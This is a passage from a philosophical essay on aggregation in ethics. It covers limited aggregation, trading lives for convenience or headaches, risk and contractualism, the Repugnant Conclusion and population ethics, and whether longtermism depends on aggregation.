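Hart argues that things that are better individually are often not better in combination. A football team whose players are each better than their counterparts can still lose to a team that plays well together. In the hospital, combining the wards puts the lost fingers in competition with a death and also allows the lost limbs to be matched with paraplegia. An additive view ignores such interactions, but limited aggregation assumes that whether a claim counts can depend on what else is at stake.

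Horton tried to show that this makes our duties depend on irrelevant facts. Suppose one pair of buttons lets us prevent either the death or the five lost limbs, and another pair lets us prevent either the paraplegia or the thousand lost fingers. If our arms are too short to reach both pairs at once, we should apparently save the limbs and then the fingers. If our arms are longer, we may save the dying man and prevent the paraplegia. Hart replies that our duties depend on whether one choice restricts the other, not on whether we press the buttons together. We should treat the choices separately if all four combinations are possible, however long our arms are, but we face a single choice if saving the limbs means that we must also save the fingers.

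This solves the problem about the length of our arms, but it brings back the problem of unchosen options. With independent buttons, we save the limbs and the fingers, although we could have prevented the death and the paraplegia. If a wiring fault removes the two mixed combinations, which we weren't going to choose anyway, we should prevent the death and the paraplegia instead, even though the people and their losses are the same. Someone who accepts Voorhoeve's story about the spare room may not mind this, but anyone who finds Privitera's objection convincing has reason to doubt that the second horn is harmless.

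### Dividing a budget

Voorhoeve presents his principle as a guide to spending on health. The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that defenders of such principles must condemn every existing public health system, since all of them treat minor ailments while some people have life-threatening ones. Voorhoeve replies that a minor ailment can become serious, as when a cold leads to a dangerous lung infection, and that in a large population this will happen to some people. Citizens may also be willing to pay more for a health service that treats their minor ailments, and if so, treating them doesn't use up money that could have saved lives.

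Tomlin objects that most decisions about health budgets are not choices between groups. Suppose a hospital has $1 million. Two people each need a life-saving operation that costs $500,000, and a billion people each need a headache pill that costs a tenth of a cent. The hospital can't help everyone, but it can help any two of these people. So no two individuals' claims compete in the way clause 2 seems to require, and Voorhoeve's principle doesn't apply.

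We could extend the principle by comparing each claim with the strongest claim on the whole budget, but this could exclude weaker claims unnecessarily. Suppose saving a dying patient costs almost nothing. The hospital will save her whatever else it does, so she needs no protection from weaker claims. Under the extended rule, the hospital would still exclude everyone with a mild impairment and spend the rest of the money on a few people with severe impairments who are very expensive to treat.

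Another approach is to settle the claims in turn, starting with the strongest. Tomlin tests this with a budget of $1 million and three groups:

| Patients | Cost of each treatment |
|---|---|
| One person who will die | $500,000 |
| 40 people facing severe impairment | $25,000 |
| 10,000 people facing mild impairment | $100 |

Suppose that ten cases of severe impairment outweigh a death, that ten cases of mild impairment outweigh a severe one, and that mild impairment is irrelevant to death. A hospital could spend $500,000 to save one dying person or to treat 20 people with severe impairments, so it treats the 20. Its remaining $500,000 could treat another 20 people with severe impairments. But for the cost of treating each of them, it could treat 250 people with mild impairments, so it spends the money on 5,000 people with mild impairments instead.

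But ten severe cases already outweigh the death. If the hospital stops at ten, it saves $250,000, enough to treat another 2,500 people for mild impairments. It would then spend money that could have helped save a life on claims that are supposed to be irrelevant when weighed against that life. If it treats all 20 severe cases, it spends money inefficiently out of respect for someone it has already decided not to save. Tomlin is unsure which option respect for that person requires.

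### Three islands in the fog

Limited aggregation has a further difficulty when a rescuer doesn't know whom she can reach. In *A new puzzle for limited aggregation*, Kowalczyk (2024) imagines a ship's captain with medicine for people on one of three islands. Without it, the only person on island A will die, 1,000 people on island B will each lose an arm, and a million people on island C will each lose a finger. As before, lost fingers are relevant to lost arms but not to a death, and the larger group takes priority whenever its claims are relevant.

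In thick fog, the captain knows only that she is between two of the islands. She can reach either, but the people on the farther one will suffer some extra stress while they wait. There are three possibilities, each with a probability of one in three:

| Closer island | Farther island | Where limited aggregation would send her |
|---|---|---|
| A: one death | B: 1,000 lost arms | The farther island |
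| B: 1,000 lost arms | C: a million lost fingers | The farther island |
| C: a million lost fingers | A: one death | The farther island |

Wherever the captain is, she should apparently go to the farther island. But each islander has a one-in-three chance of rescue either way, and going to the closer island spares them the stressful wait. So they would all prefer her to go to the closer island. If they could vote, they would unanimously replace her with a captain who promised to do so.

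A utilitarian captain doesn't have this problem. In the third row, she would save a million fingers on the closer island rather than one life on the farther one, so on her view the farther island is not always the right choice. In the fog, she can go to the closer island, as everyone wants.

Defenders of limited aggregation must choose between two versions of their view. On the ex ante version, the captain should compare the prospects people have before anyone knows where the ship is, and go to the closer island. But she then knows that if the fog cleared, she would have to turn around, whichever islands she saw. On the ex post version, she should compare what would actually happen to people in each possible situation, and go to the farther island. This worsens every islander's prospects, so it is hard to justify to any of them. Steuwer argues in an article on uncertain rescues that the ex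 post version is hard even to state precisely, because basing it on the claims people would have ex post leads to another dilemma. He concludes that this strengthens the case for the ex ante version.

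## Do everyday risks already trade deaths for convenience?

Kowalczyk's captain has to choose without knowing whom she will reach, and most choices that endanger lives are similar. Norcross argues that such choices already commit most people to something very like life for headaches. Few people think that the United States must impose a national speed limit of 50 miles per hour, although it would almost certainly save many lives each year and drivers would mainly lose convenience. Norcross calls the claim that there is no duty to impose such a limit "lives for convenience". Anyone who replies that there is a duty must then consider limits of 40 and 30, and finally a ban on private cars, which very few people are willing to accept.

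The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, estimates in *Speed limit increases are tied to 37,000 deaths over 25 years* (2019) that higher limits caused nearly 37,000 deaths in that time, including more than 1,900 in 2017. The researchers looked at traffic deaths per mile in every state from 1993 to 2017. They accounted for unemployment, young drivers and seat belt use, as AASHTO Journal's *IIHS Report Ties Increased Highway Fatalities to Rising Speed Limits* explains. Each extra 5 miles per hour raised deaths by 8% on highways and 3% on other roads, according to Gardner Web's *Study Links Higher U.S. Speed Limits to Fatalities*. States that raised their limits may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure, so the true number could be higher or lower, but Norcross's argument only requires it to be above zero. The gain to each driver is small.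 The study's author says in The Detroit Bureau that driving at 70 miles per hour instead of 65 saves at best 6½ minutes on a 100-mile trip.

Governments often weigh such gains against deaths using the value of a statistical life, the amount they will spend to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used $13.2 million in analyses with a base year of 2023. At that value, removing a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $13.20 per person, because doing so for a million people prevents one expected death. If an hour of a driver's time is worth $20, saving 6½ minutes on a trip is worth about $2.17, and about 6.1 million such savings outweigh one death.

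A person might accept a one-in-a-million risk of death for $13.20 and refuse certain death for $13.2 million or any other sum, since they couldn't use the money. But an agency that applies the $13.2 million figure to a whole population allows enough saved minutes to outweigh a death it expects to happen.

### How road deaths differ from the killing

If it is acceptable to trade lives for convenience but not to trade a life for the relief of headaches, some difference between the two must explain why. One possible difference is that nobody can tell which road deaths a lower speed limit would have prevented. Norcross answers with a case in which freak accidents have killed almost everyone in New York City. Instead of sending soldiers to find the survivors, record their names and kill them, the governor detonates a hydrogen bomb, so nobody will ever learn who they were. Norcross argues that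 this is no better than killing people whose names the governor knows.

There may not even be a fact about who would have lived. Norcross imagines a president who decides to spare one of two condemned prisoners and programs a computer to choose between them by a truly random process. The vice president unplugs the computer, and both die. There is no fact about which prisoner the computer would have spared, so nobody can say which one the vice president killed, but what he did is as bad as killing one person.

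These cases show that an unidentifiable death still matters as much as any other. They leave open whether it matters how people come to face a risk, because neither the survivors nor the prisoners gained anything from the danger, whereas drivers who risk dying on a fast road get home sooner.

Norcross replies that some victims gain nothing from higher speed limits, such as pedestrians and people who never go near a car but die from the extra air pollution. He adds that killing one person to cure other people's headaches would seem just as bad if she had a headache too and someone cured it before killing her. But that would still be a terrible bargain for her, whereas a driver can reasonably think that the time saved is worth a slightly higher risk. A closer comparison would give everyone with a headache the same tiny chance of being the one who dies, and it is much less clear that this would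 be wrong.

Consent doesn't explain the difference very well either. Only about 39% of eligible Americans voted in the 1994 congressional elections, and speed limits were not a campaign issue. Children couldn't vote and have little say over whether they travel by car, and many adults can't reach a doctor or a grocery store any other way. The fact that a higher limit makes extra deaths very probable rather than certain doesn't explain the difference either. Few people would approve of shooting someone to cure headaches, even if the revolver had a thousand chambers and one was empty.

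A lawmaker who raises a speed limit foresees deaths but doesn't intend them. Norcross thinks Jane's choice in Disneyland also answers the appeal to this difference. Even if intention matters in less extreme cases, someone who relies on it alone has to accept that enough cured headaches could outweigh a merely foreseen death, just as enough saved minutes can.

### Small risks to many people

Norcross offered a separate argument about risk in 1998, with two premises:

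1. It is better that one person dies than that five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying.
2. It is better that five million people each run that risk than that each of them has a moderate headache for a day.

Norcross points out that one person with a headache may reasonably drive to the pharmacy for a painkiller, despite a tiny risk of dying on the way. If that risk is one in a million, the Department of Transportation's figure of $13.2 million per death prevented makes the trip worthwhile for anyone who would pay more than $13.20 to avoid a day's headache. Norcross then imagines five million people making the trip separately. If each of them is right to go, five million such risks are better than five million day-long headaches. But those risks lead to five deaths on average, and the chance that nobody dies is only about 0.7%, so one death is better than the five million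 risks. By transitivity, one death is also better than five million day-long headaches.

A critic could reject the first premise because sharing a risk is fairer than letting one person bear all of it, but this fairness hardly seems worth four extra lives. Someone who thinks a death is worse than any number of headaches is more likely to reject the second premise, because at least one of the five million drivers will almost certainly die. Rejecting it implies that it would be better if all five million stayed at home in pain, even though each has good reason to go.

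Repeated choices can cause problems even when no risk is involved. Suppose someone thinks we should always give one person another year of life rather than any number of others another minute each. Parfit imagines a community of just over a million people who face this choice once for each member. Each person receives the year once and misses the minute a million times. A year contains 525,600 minutes, so everyone gains one year but misses out on about 1.9 years, and would have lived longer if the community had always chosen the minutes.

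It doesn't immediately follow that a single choice of this kind is wrong, just as one glass of wine may do no harm even though fifty would kill. But the fiftieth glass is dangerous only because of the others, while in Parfit's case the year and the minutes are worth the same however often the choice comes up. Critics of aggregation have a better reply. Nobody loses more than a minute from a single choice, but a million such choices could take a million minutes from each person's life, and nobody objects to adding up benefits within one life. So Parfit's argument is stronger against a policy of ignoring small benefits than against ignoring them once. Health services make so many such choices that they are closer to the repeated case.

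### The antidote that almost always works

Norcross's 1998 argument compares outcomes, so it may not persuade someone who cares only about which acts are permissible. Dougherty's *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance* (2013) tries to show that such a person faces a conflict too. Most people think it is wrong to cure many headaches rather than save someone's life. They also think it is permissible to expose a person to a negligible risk of death to give her a small benefit, as when someone drives a friend to the airport to spare her the subway.

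Suppose that a woman has swallowed poison that will give her a headache and then kill her. One antidote will certainly save her but won't help her headache. Another will cure both, except for a one-in-a-billion chance that it does nothing. The argument then runs as follows:

1. You may give her the chancy antidote.
2. If so, you may give it to each of any number of people in the same position, one after another.
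3. If you give it to enough people, it is almost certain that about one in every billion will die and the rest will be free of their headaches.
4. If it is permissible to make a pattern of benefits and harms almost certain, it is permissible to bring about that pattern.
5. So you may cure 999,999,999 people's headaches rather than save one person's life.

After a billion doses, the chance that someone has died is about 63%. After ten billion, it is more than 99.99%.

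In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit wrote that we shouldn't ignore a very small chance if we will take it a very large number of times. This suggests that step 2 is false. Dougherty answers with the case of someone who leaves home and wonders whether the gas is still on. Whether he should go back on Tuesday depends on that day's risk and inconvenience, not on what he did last week. Earlier risks would matter if they increased later ones, as when every child who boards a small lifeboat doubles its chance of sinking. The doses of antidote don't affect one another in this way.

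Kirkpatrick (2017), in *Permissibility and the Aggregation of Risks*, argues that Dougherty relies on an ambiguity between being permitted to do each of several things and being permitted to do all of them. For example, you may promise your only spare ticket to either of two friends, but not to both. But the second promise is wrong because of the first, whereas no dose of the antidote makes any other dose more dangerous. Someone who allows each dose but forbids the whole series has to explain how a doctor who never gives a patient the wrong drug could still do something wrong.

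In *Great Risks from Small Benefits Grow* (2021), Sayid Bnefsi instead rejects step 4, arguing that it matters morally whether someone acts with statistical knowledge or with knowledge about an individual. A city that builds a long tunnel may be almost certain that some worker will die in an accident, but that doesn't entitle it to leave a particular trapped worker to die so that the tunnel can open on time.

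But Dougherty describes a case where statistical knowledge doesn't seem to be enough of an excuse. A billion people have swallowed the poison, and a roulette wheel will distribute vials of antidote among them at random. You can make a billion vials that save lives but leave the headaches, or one fewer than a billion that also cure the headaches. If you make the better antidote, one person will get no vial and die, and nobody can know beforehand who. Dougherty thinks making the better antidote would clearly be wrong. Readers who would gladly take a one-in-a-billion risk to be rid of a headache may disagree, since each of the billion people would face that risk.

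### Does risk defeat limited aggregation?

Dougherty doesn't say which of the two conflicting beliefs we should give up. Defenders of limited aggregation can't easily give up the one about risk, since even a drive to the shops carries a tiny chance of killing someone. In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, Lazar tries to extend their view to such cases by discounting what people have at stake by its probability.

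Horton (2020) argues in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* that no adequate version of limited aggregation is possible, and that the only plausible response is full aggregation. In his main case, a corridor has a vast number of rooms on each side, say a billion. Each room on the left contains a person with a headache, and each room on the right contains someone else. There is a button between each pair of rooms. Pressing it cures the headache on the left and gives the person on the right one ticket in a lottery with a billion tickets. At the end of the corridor, one ticket is drawn at random, and whoever holds it, if anyone does, dies.

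In Horton's lottery, each of a billion buttons cures one headache at a tiny risk of killing someone, and pressing them all is certain to kill exactly one person. Pressing a single button seems no worse than driving to fetch someone an aspirin, which also puts other people at a tiny risk, so each press is permissible and perhaps even required. But pressing every button cures a billion headaches by killing one person, which limited aggregation forbids. Because the death is certain, Horton doesn't need Dougherty's step from "almost certain" to "certain".

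Wu, in *Aggregation and Reductio*, defends limited aggregation against this argument. He thinks the trouble comes from three principles about successive choices:

- A choice within a series has the same moral status as an otherwise identical choice that someone faces alone.
- If each choice in a series is permissible, the whole series is permissible.
- If a series is permissible, it is also permissible to choose its final outcome directly.

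Wu shows that these principles cause the same trouble without any risk. Suppose that limited aggregation tells us to save twenty arms rather than one life, and twenty fingers rather than one arm, but one life rather than any number of fingers. A rescuer knows that she will face three choices, each about different people:

| Day | Options | What she should save |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Two lives or 40 arms | The arms |
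| Tuesday | 80 arms or 1,600 fingers | The fingers |
| Wednesday | 3,200 fingers or one life | The life |

If she follows this advice, she saves one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers. The opposite choices would have saved twice as many of each.

A defender of limited aggregation therefore has to reject at least one of the principles. Wu argues that other people have reason to do so too. Suppose a woman could spare a hundred people an hour of great pain by enduring one more second of it herself. It seems that she must. But a billion such seconds would fill almost 32 years, and many people think she can't be morally required to endure that much.

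According to Wu, the principles combine two ways of choosing over time. On what he calls the Immediate Perspective, the rescuer considers only what each day's choice affects, so she saves the arms on Monday. On the Planning Perspective, she compares whole series of choices and saves the two lives on Monday because that belongs to the best series.

Horton objects to both perspectives. If the rescuer could choose between the two final results on Monday, she should surely choose the larger one, and Horton sees no reason for her to settle for half just because the choices come on separate days. And if she has a weak heart, the Planning Perspective makes her decision on Monday depend on whether she expects to live until Wednesday. Wu replies that each objection persuades only someone who already favors the other perspective. A defender of limited aggregation should pick one perspective and reject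 the objection to it.

This is a good answer to the charge that limited aggregation contradicts itself, but either choice has a drawback that full aggregation avoids. If lives, arms and fingers have fixed weights, the best choice on each day also leads to the best total. The comparison with the woman in pain is not very close. She may refuse to suffer for decades because the life she would be giving up is her own, while the rescuer gives up nothing by saving twice as many people.

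### Contractualism before and after the fact

Scanlon's test is whether someone could reasonably reject a principle, but a person's objection to a risk may be weak before anyone is hurt and very strong afterwards. Suppose that an illness will give ten million people a bad headache unless the government vaccinates them all, and that the vaccine has a one-in-ten-million chance of killing each person. Nearly everyone would accept so small a risk to avoid a bad headache, so ex ante contractualism, which is based only on people's prospects, permits the vaccination. Ex post contractualism forbids it, because someone who dies has a far stronger objection than someone with a headache.

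Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, uses a sequence of cases from Michael Otsuka to show that it can matter how the risk arises. In terms of the vaccine, there are three possibilities:

- **Gene:** exactly one person has an undetectable gene that makes the vaccine fatal.
- **Vial:** exactly one dose is deadly, and a truly random process determines who gets it.
- **Separate chances:** each dose has its own independent chance of killing. There is then about a 37% chance that nobody dies, a 37% chance that one person does, and a 26% chance of two or more deaths.

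Sophia Reibetanz holds that we may anticipate the victim's objection when we know that someone will die, as in Gene and Vial, but not when the harm isn't guaranteed. Steuwer objects that this makes too much depend on certainty. If there were a tiny chance that the deadly vial would break before use, her view would permit the vaccination, because the death would no longer be guaranteed. He suggests that ex post contractualists should instead discount the objection of whoever fares worst by the chance that nobody is harmed. When each person's risk is separate, that objection has 63% of the strength of an objection to certain death, which makes it far stronger than an objection to a headache.

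Steuwer defends an ex ante view that relies on objective risks. In Gene, there is a particular person whom the vaccine would certainly kill. Nobody knows who she is, but she can object to a 100% risk of death, so on his view the vaccination would be wrong. In Vial, nobody's fate is settled beforehand and everyone's objective risk is one in ten million, so the vaccination would be permissible. This view takes account of the unknown victim's objection in Gene, but it makes the decision depend on a biological detail that changes neither the number of deaths nor what anyone knows about their own risk.

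The more common ex ante view, which judges each person's objection by what is known about their risk, has trouble with one of Otsuka's original cases. To avert a disaster, a government must release a hazard over either Florida or California. In Florida, a known man, Bob Johnson, will lose his leg. In California, exactly one of 40 million people will die, and nobody knows which. Bob has a much stronger objection than anyone with a one-in-40-million risk of death, so if we compare people one at a time, we should spare his leg and let a Californian die.

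An ex ante view might also permit a lottery in which the government cures ten million headaches and then has the police kill one of the patients at random. Everyone's prospects are the same as with the vaccine. James Lenman avoids this result by adding that whoever imposes a risk must be able to take reasonable precautions and act with regard for other people's safety. Doctors can do this when they vaccinate people, but nobody can while running a lottery designed to kill. Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), requires each step of a procedure to be justifiable when someone takes it. The police could not justify the last step to the patient they were about to kill. If a machine killed the loser automatically, the lottery might pass Frick's test, but it would still fail Lenman's.

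The legal scholar Barbara Fried doubts that contractualists can find a workable position between the two views. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, she argues that many of their principles seem to be aggregation under a different name, and that the others would rule out nearly all ordinary activity. An ex post view gives somebody grounds to reject almost any useful project, because a new bridge or a faster road may eventually kill someone. An ex ante view permits such projects, but for much the same reason a utilitarian would.

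When everyone shares the risks and benefits equally, ex ante contractualists and utilitarians will agree, as the vaccine shows. Let h be the badness of a headache, L the badness of a death, and N the number of people. With one expected death, a utilitarian approves of the vaccine if N × h > L. Each person who weighs her own risk by its probability wants it if h > L ÷ N, which is the same condition.

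Fried's charge is hard to answer for vaccines, and for speed limits to the extent that the people at risk are also the ones who save time. It is weaker when one person bears the whole risk. Fried acknowledges that the two approaches can give different answers when people know beforehand that the risks are uneven, though she thinks this is unusual for bodily harm. Norcross's killing is such a case if everyone knows who the victim would be. An ex ante contractualist can therefore accept some deaths for the sake of convenience and still refuse to kill that person. But if ten million people with headaches would each gladly take a one-in-ten-million chance of dying to be cured, the same contractualist has to allow the cure, even when it is certain that one of them will die.

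## What if the pleasure belongs to people not yet created?

Everyone who takes the vaccine already exists, and is usually better off for it. Creating new people who would feel pleasure can raise the total without making anyone better off, because a person who is never created isn't deprived of anything.

The total view ranks populations by total welfare alone, so this difference doesn't affect the ranking. Creating a person with 50 units of welfare raises the total by as much as giving 50 more units to someone already alive.

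### The Repugnant Conclusion

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit worked out what this implies for very large populations. Suppose that ten billion people each have an excellent life, with a welfare of 100, and that a life at 0 is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. Their total welfare is one trillion. A different population of more than a trillion people, each with a welfare of 1, would have a larger total. Their lives would be, in Parfit's phrase, "barely worth living", but on the total view their population would be better. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. The same holds if each life has a welfare of only 0.01, as long as there are more than 100 trillion people.

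Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, discusses a harsher version, the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which adds lives full of suffering to the larger population. If that population also includes ten billion people with a welfare of −100, they reduce its total by a trillion, so it takes more than two trillion barely good lives to outweigh the ten billion excellent ones. Arrhenius notes that someone might accept the first conclusion and reject this one because suffering matters more than happiness. But giving suffering a fixed extra weight doesn't avoid the conclusion. If suffering counts ten times as much, more than 11 trillion barely good lives still outweigh the excellent ones.

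Life for headaches has a similar structure, in that many tiny amounts together outweigh something large. But it takes a life from an existing person, while in Parfit's comparison nobody dies and the ten billion people with excellent lives never exist. One could accept the Repugnant Conclusion and still refuse to kill anyone to prevent headaches, however many. One could also accept life for headaches but reject the Repugnant Conclusion, by counting only benefits to people who already exist.

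If we combine the two cases, it no longer takes an enormous crowd to outweigh a death, because a whole life, even one barely worth living, may contain far more welfare than a cup of coffee provides. If an early death reduces someone's lifetime welfare from 100 to 50, 51 new lives with a welfare of 1 each outweigh that loss.

### Replacing one person with another

On the total view, a single new life can outweigh a death. Suppose that a spaceship can support only a fixed number of passengers, and that each good year of life is worth one unit of welfare. Ruth is forty and will live to eighty. If she died painlessly tonight, there would be room for a new person with a lifetime welfare of 90. If Ruth lives, the total is her 80 units. If she dies, it is 130, which is the 40 she has already had plus the newcomer's 90. The total view therefore ranks her death and replacement above her survival.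 Even a newcomer with a lifetime welfare of 41 would be enough, because Ruth's first forty years count either way.

Utilitarians can reply that it would be better to find room for both, and that passengers who knew they could be replaced would live in fear. These are good reasons in practice, but, as with the surgeon, we can change the example so that neither applies. The problem also arises without a killing. Suppose a doctor can pay either for Ruth's cure or for the fertility treatment that would lead to the newcomer's birth. The cure is worth 40 units and the treatment 90, so the total view favors the treatment, but most people think the doctor should save Ruth.

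One way to explain this is to count only people who will exist whatever we do, which includes Ruth but not the newcomer. But this also excludes a child who would live in constant agony if we created her, so her suffering would be no reason against creating her. We could instead count the suffering of possible people and ignore their happiness. But every child has some chance of a terrible life, so there would then be a reason against having any child, and the child's possible happiness would do nothing to offset it.

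Counting only people who will exist whatever we choose also gives strange results about the distant future. *How to neglect the long term* (Wilkinson 2023) compares outcomes like the following, in which a community either uses up or conserves its resources. Such a large decision affects who meets whom and when they have children, so different people will be born in each case.

| | One million people alive now | 100 million future people |
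|---|---|---|
| Use up resources | 100 each | 20 each |
| Conserve resources | 90 each | 100 each, but different people |

With these figures, conserving produces almost five times as much total welfare, a much higher average and less inequality. But using up the resources is better for everyone alive now and worse for nobody, since the future people with welfare of 20 would not have existed if the resources had been conserved. As Wilkinson points out, anyone who therefore denies that conserving is better must say that an outcome can have higher total welfare, a higher average and less inequality without being better.

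This approach may not even avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. If the small, happy population and the huge, barely happy one have no members in common, neither is worse for anyone, so there may be no reason to prefer the small one.

### Changing the sum

Critical-level theories count a new life as an improvement only if its welfare is above some level, c. They add up each person's welfare minus c. If c is 10, each life with a welfare of 1 contributes −9, so no number of them can be better than ten billion excellent lives. But it follows that creating a person who enjoys her life and harms nobody can make the world worse. Creating 13 people with a welfare of 1 (−117 in total) would even be worse than creating one person in agony with a welfare of −100 (−110). Spears and Budolfson (2021), in *Repugnant conclusions*, point out that such theories can also rank one population above another that is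 both larger and better off. With c at 10, a hundred people with a welfare of 1 (−900) rank above a thousand people with a welfare of 5 (−5,000).

Average utilitarianism ranks populations by their average welfare. It ranks ten billion people at 100 above any number at 1, but it too can favor creating people in agony. Suppose a thousand people have a welfare of 100. Adding ten people at −100 lowers the average to about 98, while adding a thousand people at 50 lowers it to 75, so adding the ten in agony is better on this view.

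Both theories can also favor replacing Ruth, whose death means a loss of 40 units. With c at 10, the newcomer, at 90, contributes 80, which more than makes up for that loss. On the average view, in a large population, the newcomer's welfare has to be more than 40 units above the average to make up for the death, so 90 is enough whenever the average is below 50.

A more direct reply is that letting Ruth die wrongs her, whoever takes her place. Side constraints forbid killing her, and a contractualist can add that the doctor must be able to justify letting her die. Ruth has a strong objection that a newcomer who is never conceived cannot match. This view also explains why it is wrong to create a child who will live in agony, since the child will exist and can object. It has more difficulty with the wasted resources, because the future people at 20 have lives worth living and could not have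 had better ones, so it is hard to say what they could object to.

The appeal to Ruth's objection also does not change the ranking of outcomes. Someone who accepts the total view's ranking but forbids the doctor to act on it must still think it would be better if Ruth died by accident and the newcomer took her place.

### Can any ranking avoid these results?

Arrhenius has proved several theorems showing that no ranking of populations can satisfy a short list of plausible conditions. One of them uses these five, all of which assume that other things are equal:

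- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
- General Non-Extreme Priority: for some number of people, giving all of them excellent lives instead of barely good ones is at least as good as giving one other person a slightly better life.
- Non-Elitism: slightly lowering one person's welfare doesn't make things worse if it raises enough worse-off people to that person's new level.
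- Weak Non-Sadism: some number of lives of suffering is so bad that adding any number of good lives would be at least as good as adding them.
- Weak Quality Addition: whoever else exists, there is some number of excellent lives, and some number of terrible ones, such that adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible ones together with any number of barely good lives.

The total view violates Weak Quality Addition because it implies that enough barely good lives outweigh everything else. Average utilitarianism and theories with a critical level above zero violate Weak Non-Sadism, as the examples with people in agony suggest.

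The proof applies Non-Elitism and General Non-Extreme Priority repeatedly, connecting excellent lives to barely good ones through many slight differences in welfare, much as Norcross's sequence connects a death to headaches. One can therefore resist the proof in similar ways, by giving up transitivity or by saying that some lives are superior in value and that no finite number of slight steps leads down from them to lives barely worth living.

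The Swedish philosopher Simon Knutsson instead denies that an acceptable theory must let gains in happiness make up for someone else's suffering. General Non-Extreme Priority sometimes requires this, because it lets a miserable person's life get slightly worse so that others can have excellent lives instead of barely good ones. The theorems therefore don't trouble Knutsson. But the condition allows any number of people to gain from that slight loss. Rejecting it in such cases means that a billion people should have barely good lives instead of excellent ones to spare one miserable person a slightly worse headache.

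Many philosophers have concluded that the Repugnant Conclusion is not such a bad result, or at least not a decisive one. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 philosophers, economists and other researchers agreed that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. Their joint statement neither endorses nor opposes the conclusion itself, and they disagree about why theories need not avoid it. Some distrust intuitions about enormous populations. Others think that the huge population could never exist, so theories that disagree about it may agree about every real decision. Others think that the idea of a life barely worth living isn't clear enough to test a theory.

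Zuber and colleagues also quote Parfit's later admission that it was a mistake to reject strong arguments just because their conclusions seem implausible. But the signatories have different reasons, so their agreement is weak evidence for any one of those reasons. The statement also leaves open whether avoiding the conclusion is desirable, so a critic who trusts her intuition about the huge population can still count that intuition against the total view.

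Spears and Budolfson argue that avoiding repugnant conclusions can't help us choose between theories, because every plausible theory implies some. Discussions of Parfit's case usually suppose that nobody exists apart from the two populations, but every real choice leaves some people unaffected, if only the dead. In one of their examples, ten people have a welfare of −10 whatever we do, and we can add either ten people at 9 or 10,000 people at one millionth of a unit:

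| | Add ten people at 9 | Add 10,000 people at 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | −10 | −99.99 |
| Average welfare | −0.5 | About −0.01 |

The total view ranks adding the ten good lives higher. Average utilitarianism ranks adding the 10,000 lives that are barely worth living higher, because with the first ten people in misery, adding so many more people raises the average further. Spears and Budolfson prove that a large class of theories, including average utilitarianism and its prioritarian relatives, shares this problem. Given some population whose welfare is the same either way, each of these theories ranks adding both lives of suffering and enough barely good lives above adding excellent lives.

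Critical-level theories escape that result but not a broader version that also counts tiny benefits to people who exist anyway. The paper argues that on every plausible ranking there are cases in which enough of these benefits make it better to create lives of suffering than excellent lives. This is close to trading a life for the relief of many headaches, and the paper connects it with Fleurbaey and Tungodden's theorem about fixed populations.

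A critic of the total view could reply that it leads to the repugnant choice whoever else exists, while average utilitarianism does so only given certain background populations. Spears and Budolfson think this difference is irrelevant, since the ten miserable people have nothing to do with what seems repugnant about the choice. That is a fair point about the choice itself, but someone comparing theories may still prefer the one that leads to it less often. Variable-value theories are a compromise between the two, working like the total view for small populations and more like the average view for large ones. In *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, Spears and Stefánsson (2021) argue that, given plausible assumptions about how many people have lived and will live, and how well, these theories also have implications that should seem repugnant to anyone who rejects the total view because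 of Parfit's case.

All of these theorems assume that populations are finite. If the universe contains infinitely many people with good lives, total welfare is infinite, and it stays infinite whether a million people die or a billion headaches go away. We therefore can't use a plain sum to decide whether the deaths or the headaches matter more. We can instead add up only the differences that an act makes to each person, which restores the ordinary calculation if the act affects a finite number of people. But this requires matching the people in one outcome with the same people in the other, which is impossible when a choice determines who will be born. The differences may also have no sum if the effects continue forever.

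### Does the case for the far future depend on adding up?

Longtermism is the view that, in at least some of our most important decisions, the best option is whichever is best for the long-term future. One reason for this view is that a huge number of people may live in the future. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill put the expected number at 100 trillion or more, even on a very conservative estimate. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) argues that the moral case for giving these people priority depends on a kind of aggregation that many people reject. She sets aside the puzzles about creating people and assumes that future people have claims just like ours.

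In her main example, a philanthropist called Arthur can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients. He can instead fund research that lowers a country's risk of a fatal disaster caused by artificial intelligence from one in a million to one in two million. The country has 100 million people, so the research saves 50 lives in expectation. But it reduces each person's risk of death by only one in two million, while the treatment takes each patient from certain death to almost certain survival. If we compare people's prospects one at a time, Arthur should pay for the treatment.

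Limited aggregation gives the same answer if such small risks are irrelevant to a certain death. Curran argues that they are, using a version of Voorhoeve's test. Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a road, and crossing it carries a very small risk that a car will kill him. Most people think he must cross. His claim to avoid the risk is therefore irrelevant to the child's claim to live, and by the same reasoning the 100 million claims are irrelevant to the patients' claims.

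The research saves 50 lives in expectation, but the disaster will kill either everyone in the country or nobody, never 50 people. An ex post view, which looks at how people actually fare, therefore doesn't favor the research on the ground that it saves 50 lives. It would if each person's risk were independent, since about 50 more people would then die without the research. If Arthur treats the patients, he can be almost sure that nobody will die as a result. Curran concludes that Arthur should discount each of the 100 million objections almost to nothing, and that he can't justify leaving ten people to die by pointing to deaths he doesn't expect.

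It doesn't help if the disaster is likely to begin with, because for Curran what matters is how much an act reduces each person's risk, and people can rarely change the far future with much confidence. She allows for exceptions, such as leaving money in trust. She also acknowledges that her argument applies to much more than the far future. Preparing for earthquakes or floods, for example, may only slightly reduce the risk of a disaster that will probably not happen. So one could accept her reasoning and treat it as an objection to limited aggregation. Curran is drawn both to saving the individual and to allowing work on catastrophic risks, and suspects that no consistent theory can do both.

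Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, comes to a similar conclusion. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* applies the idea to charitable giving. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. The argument has three steps:

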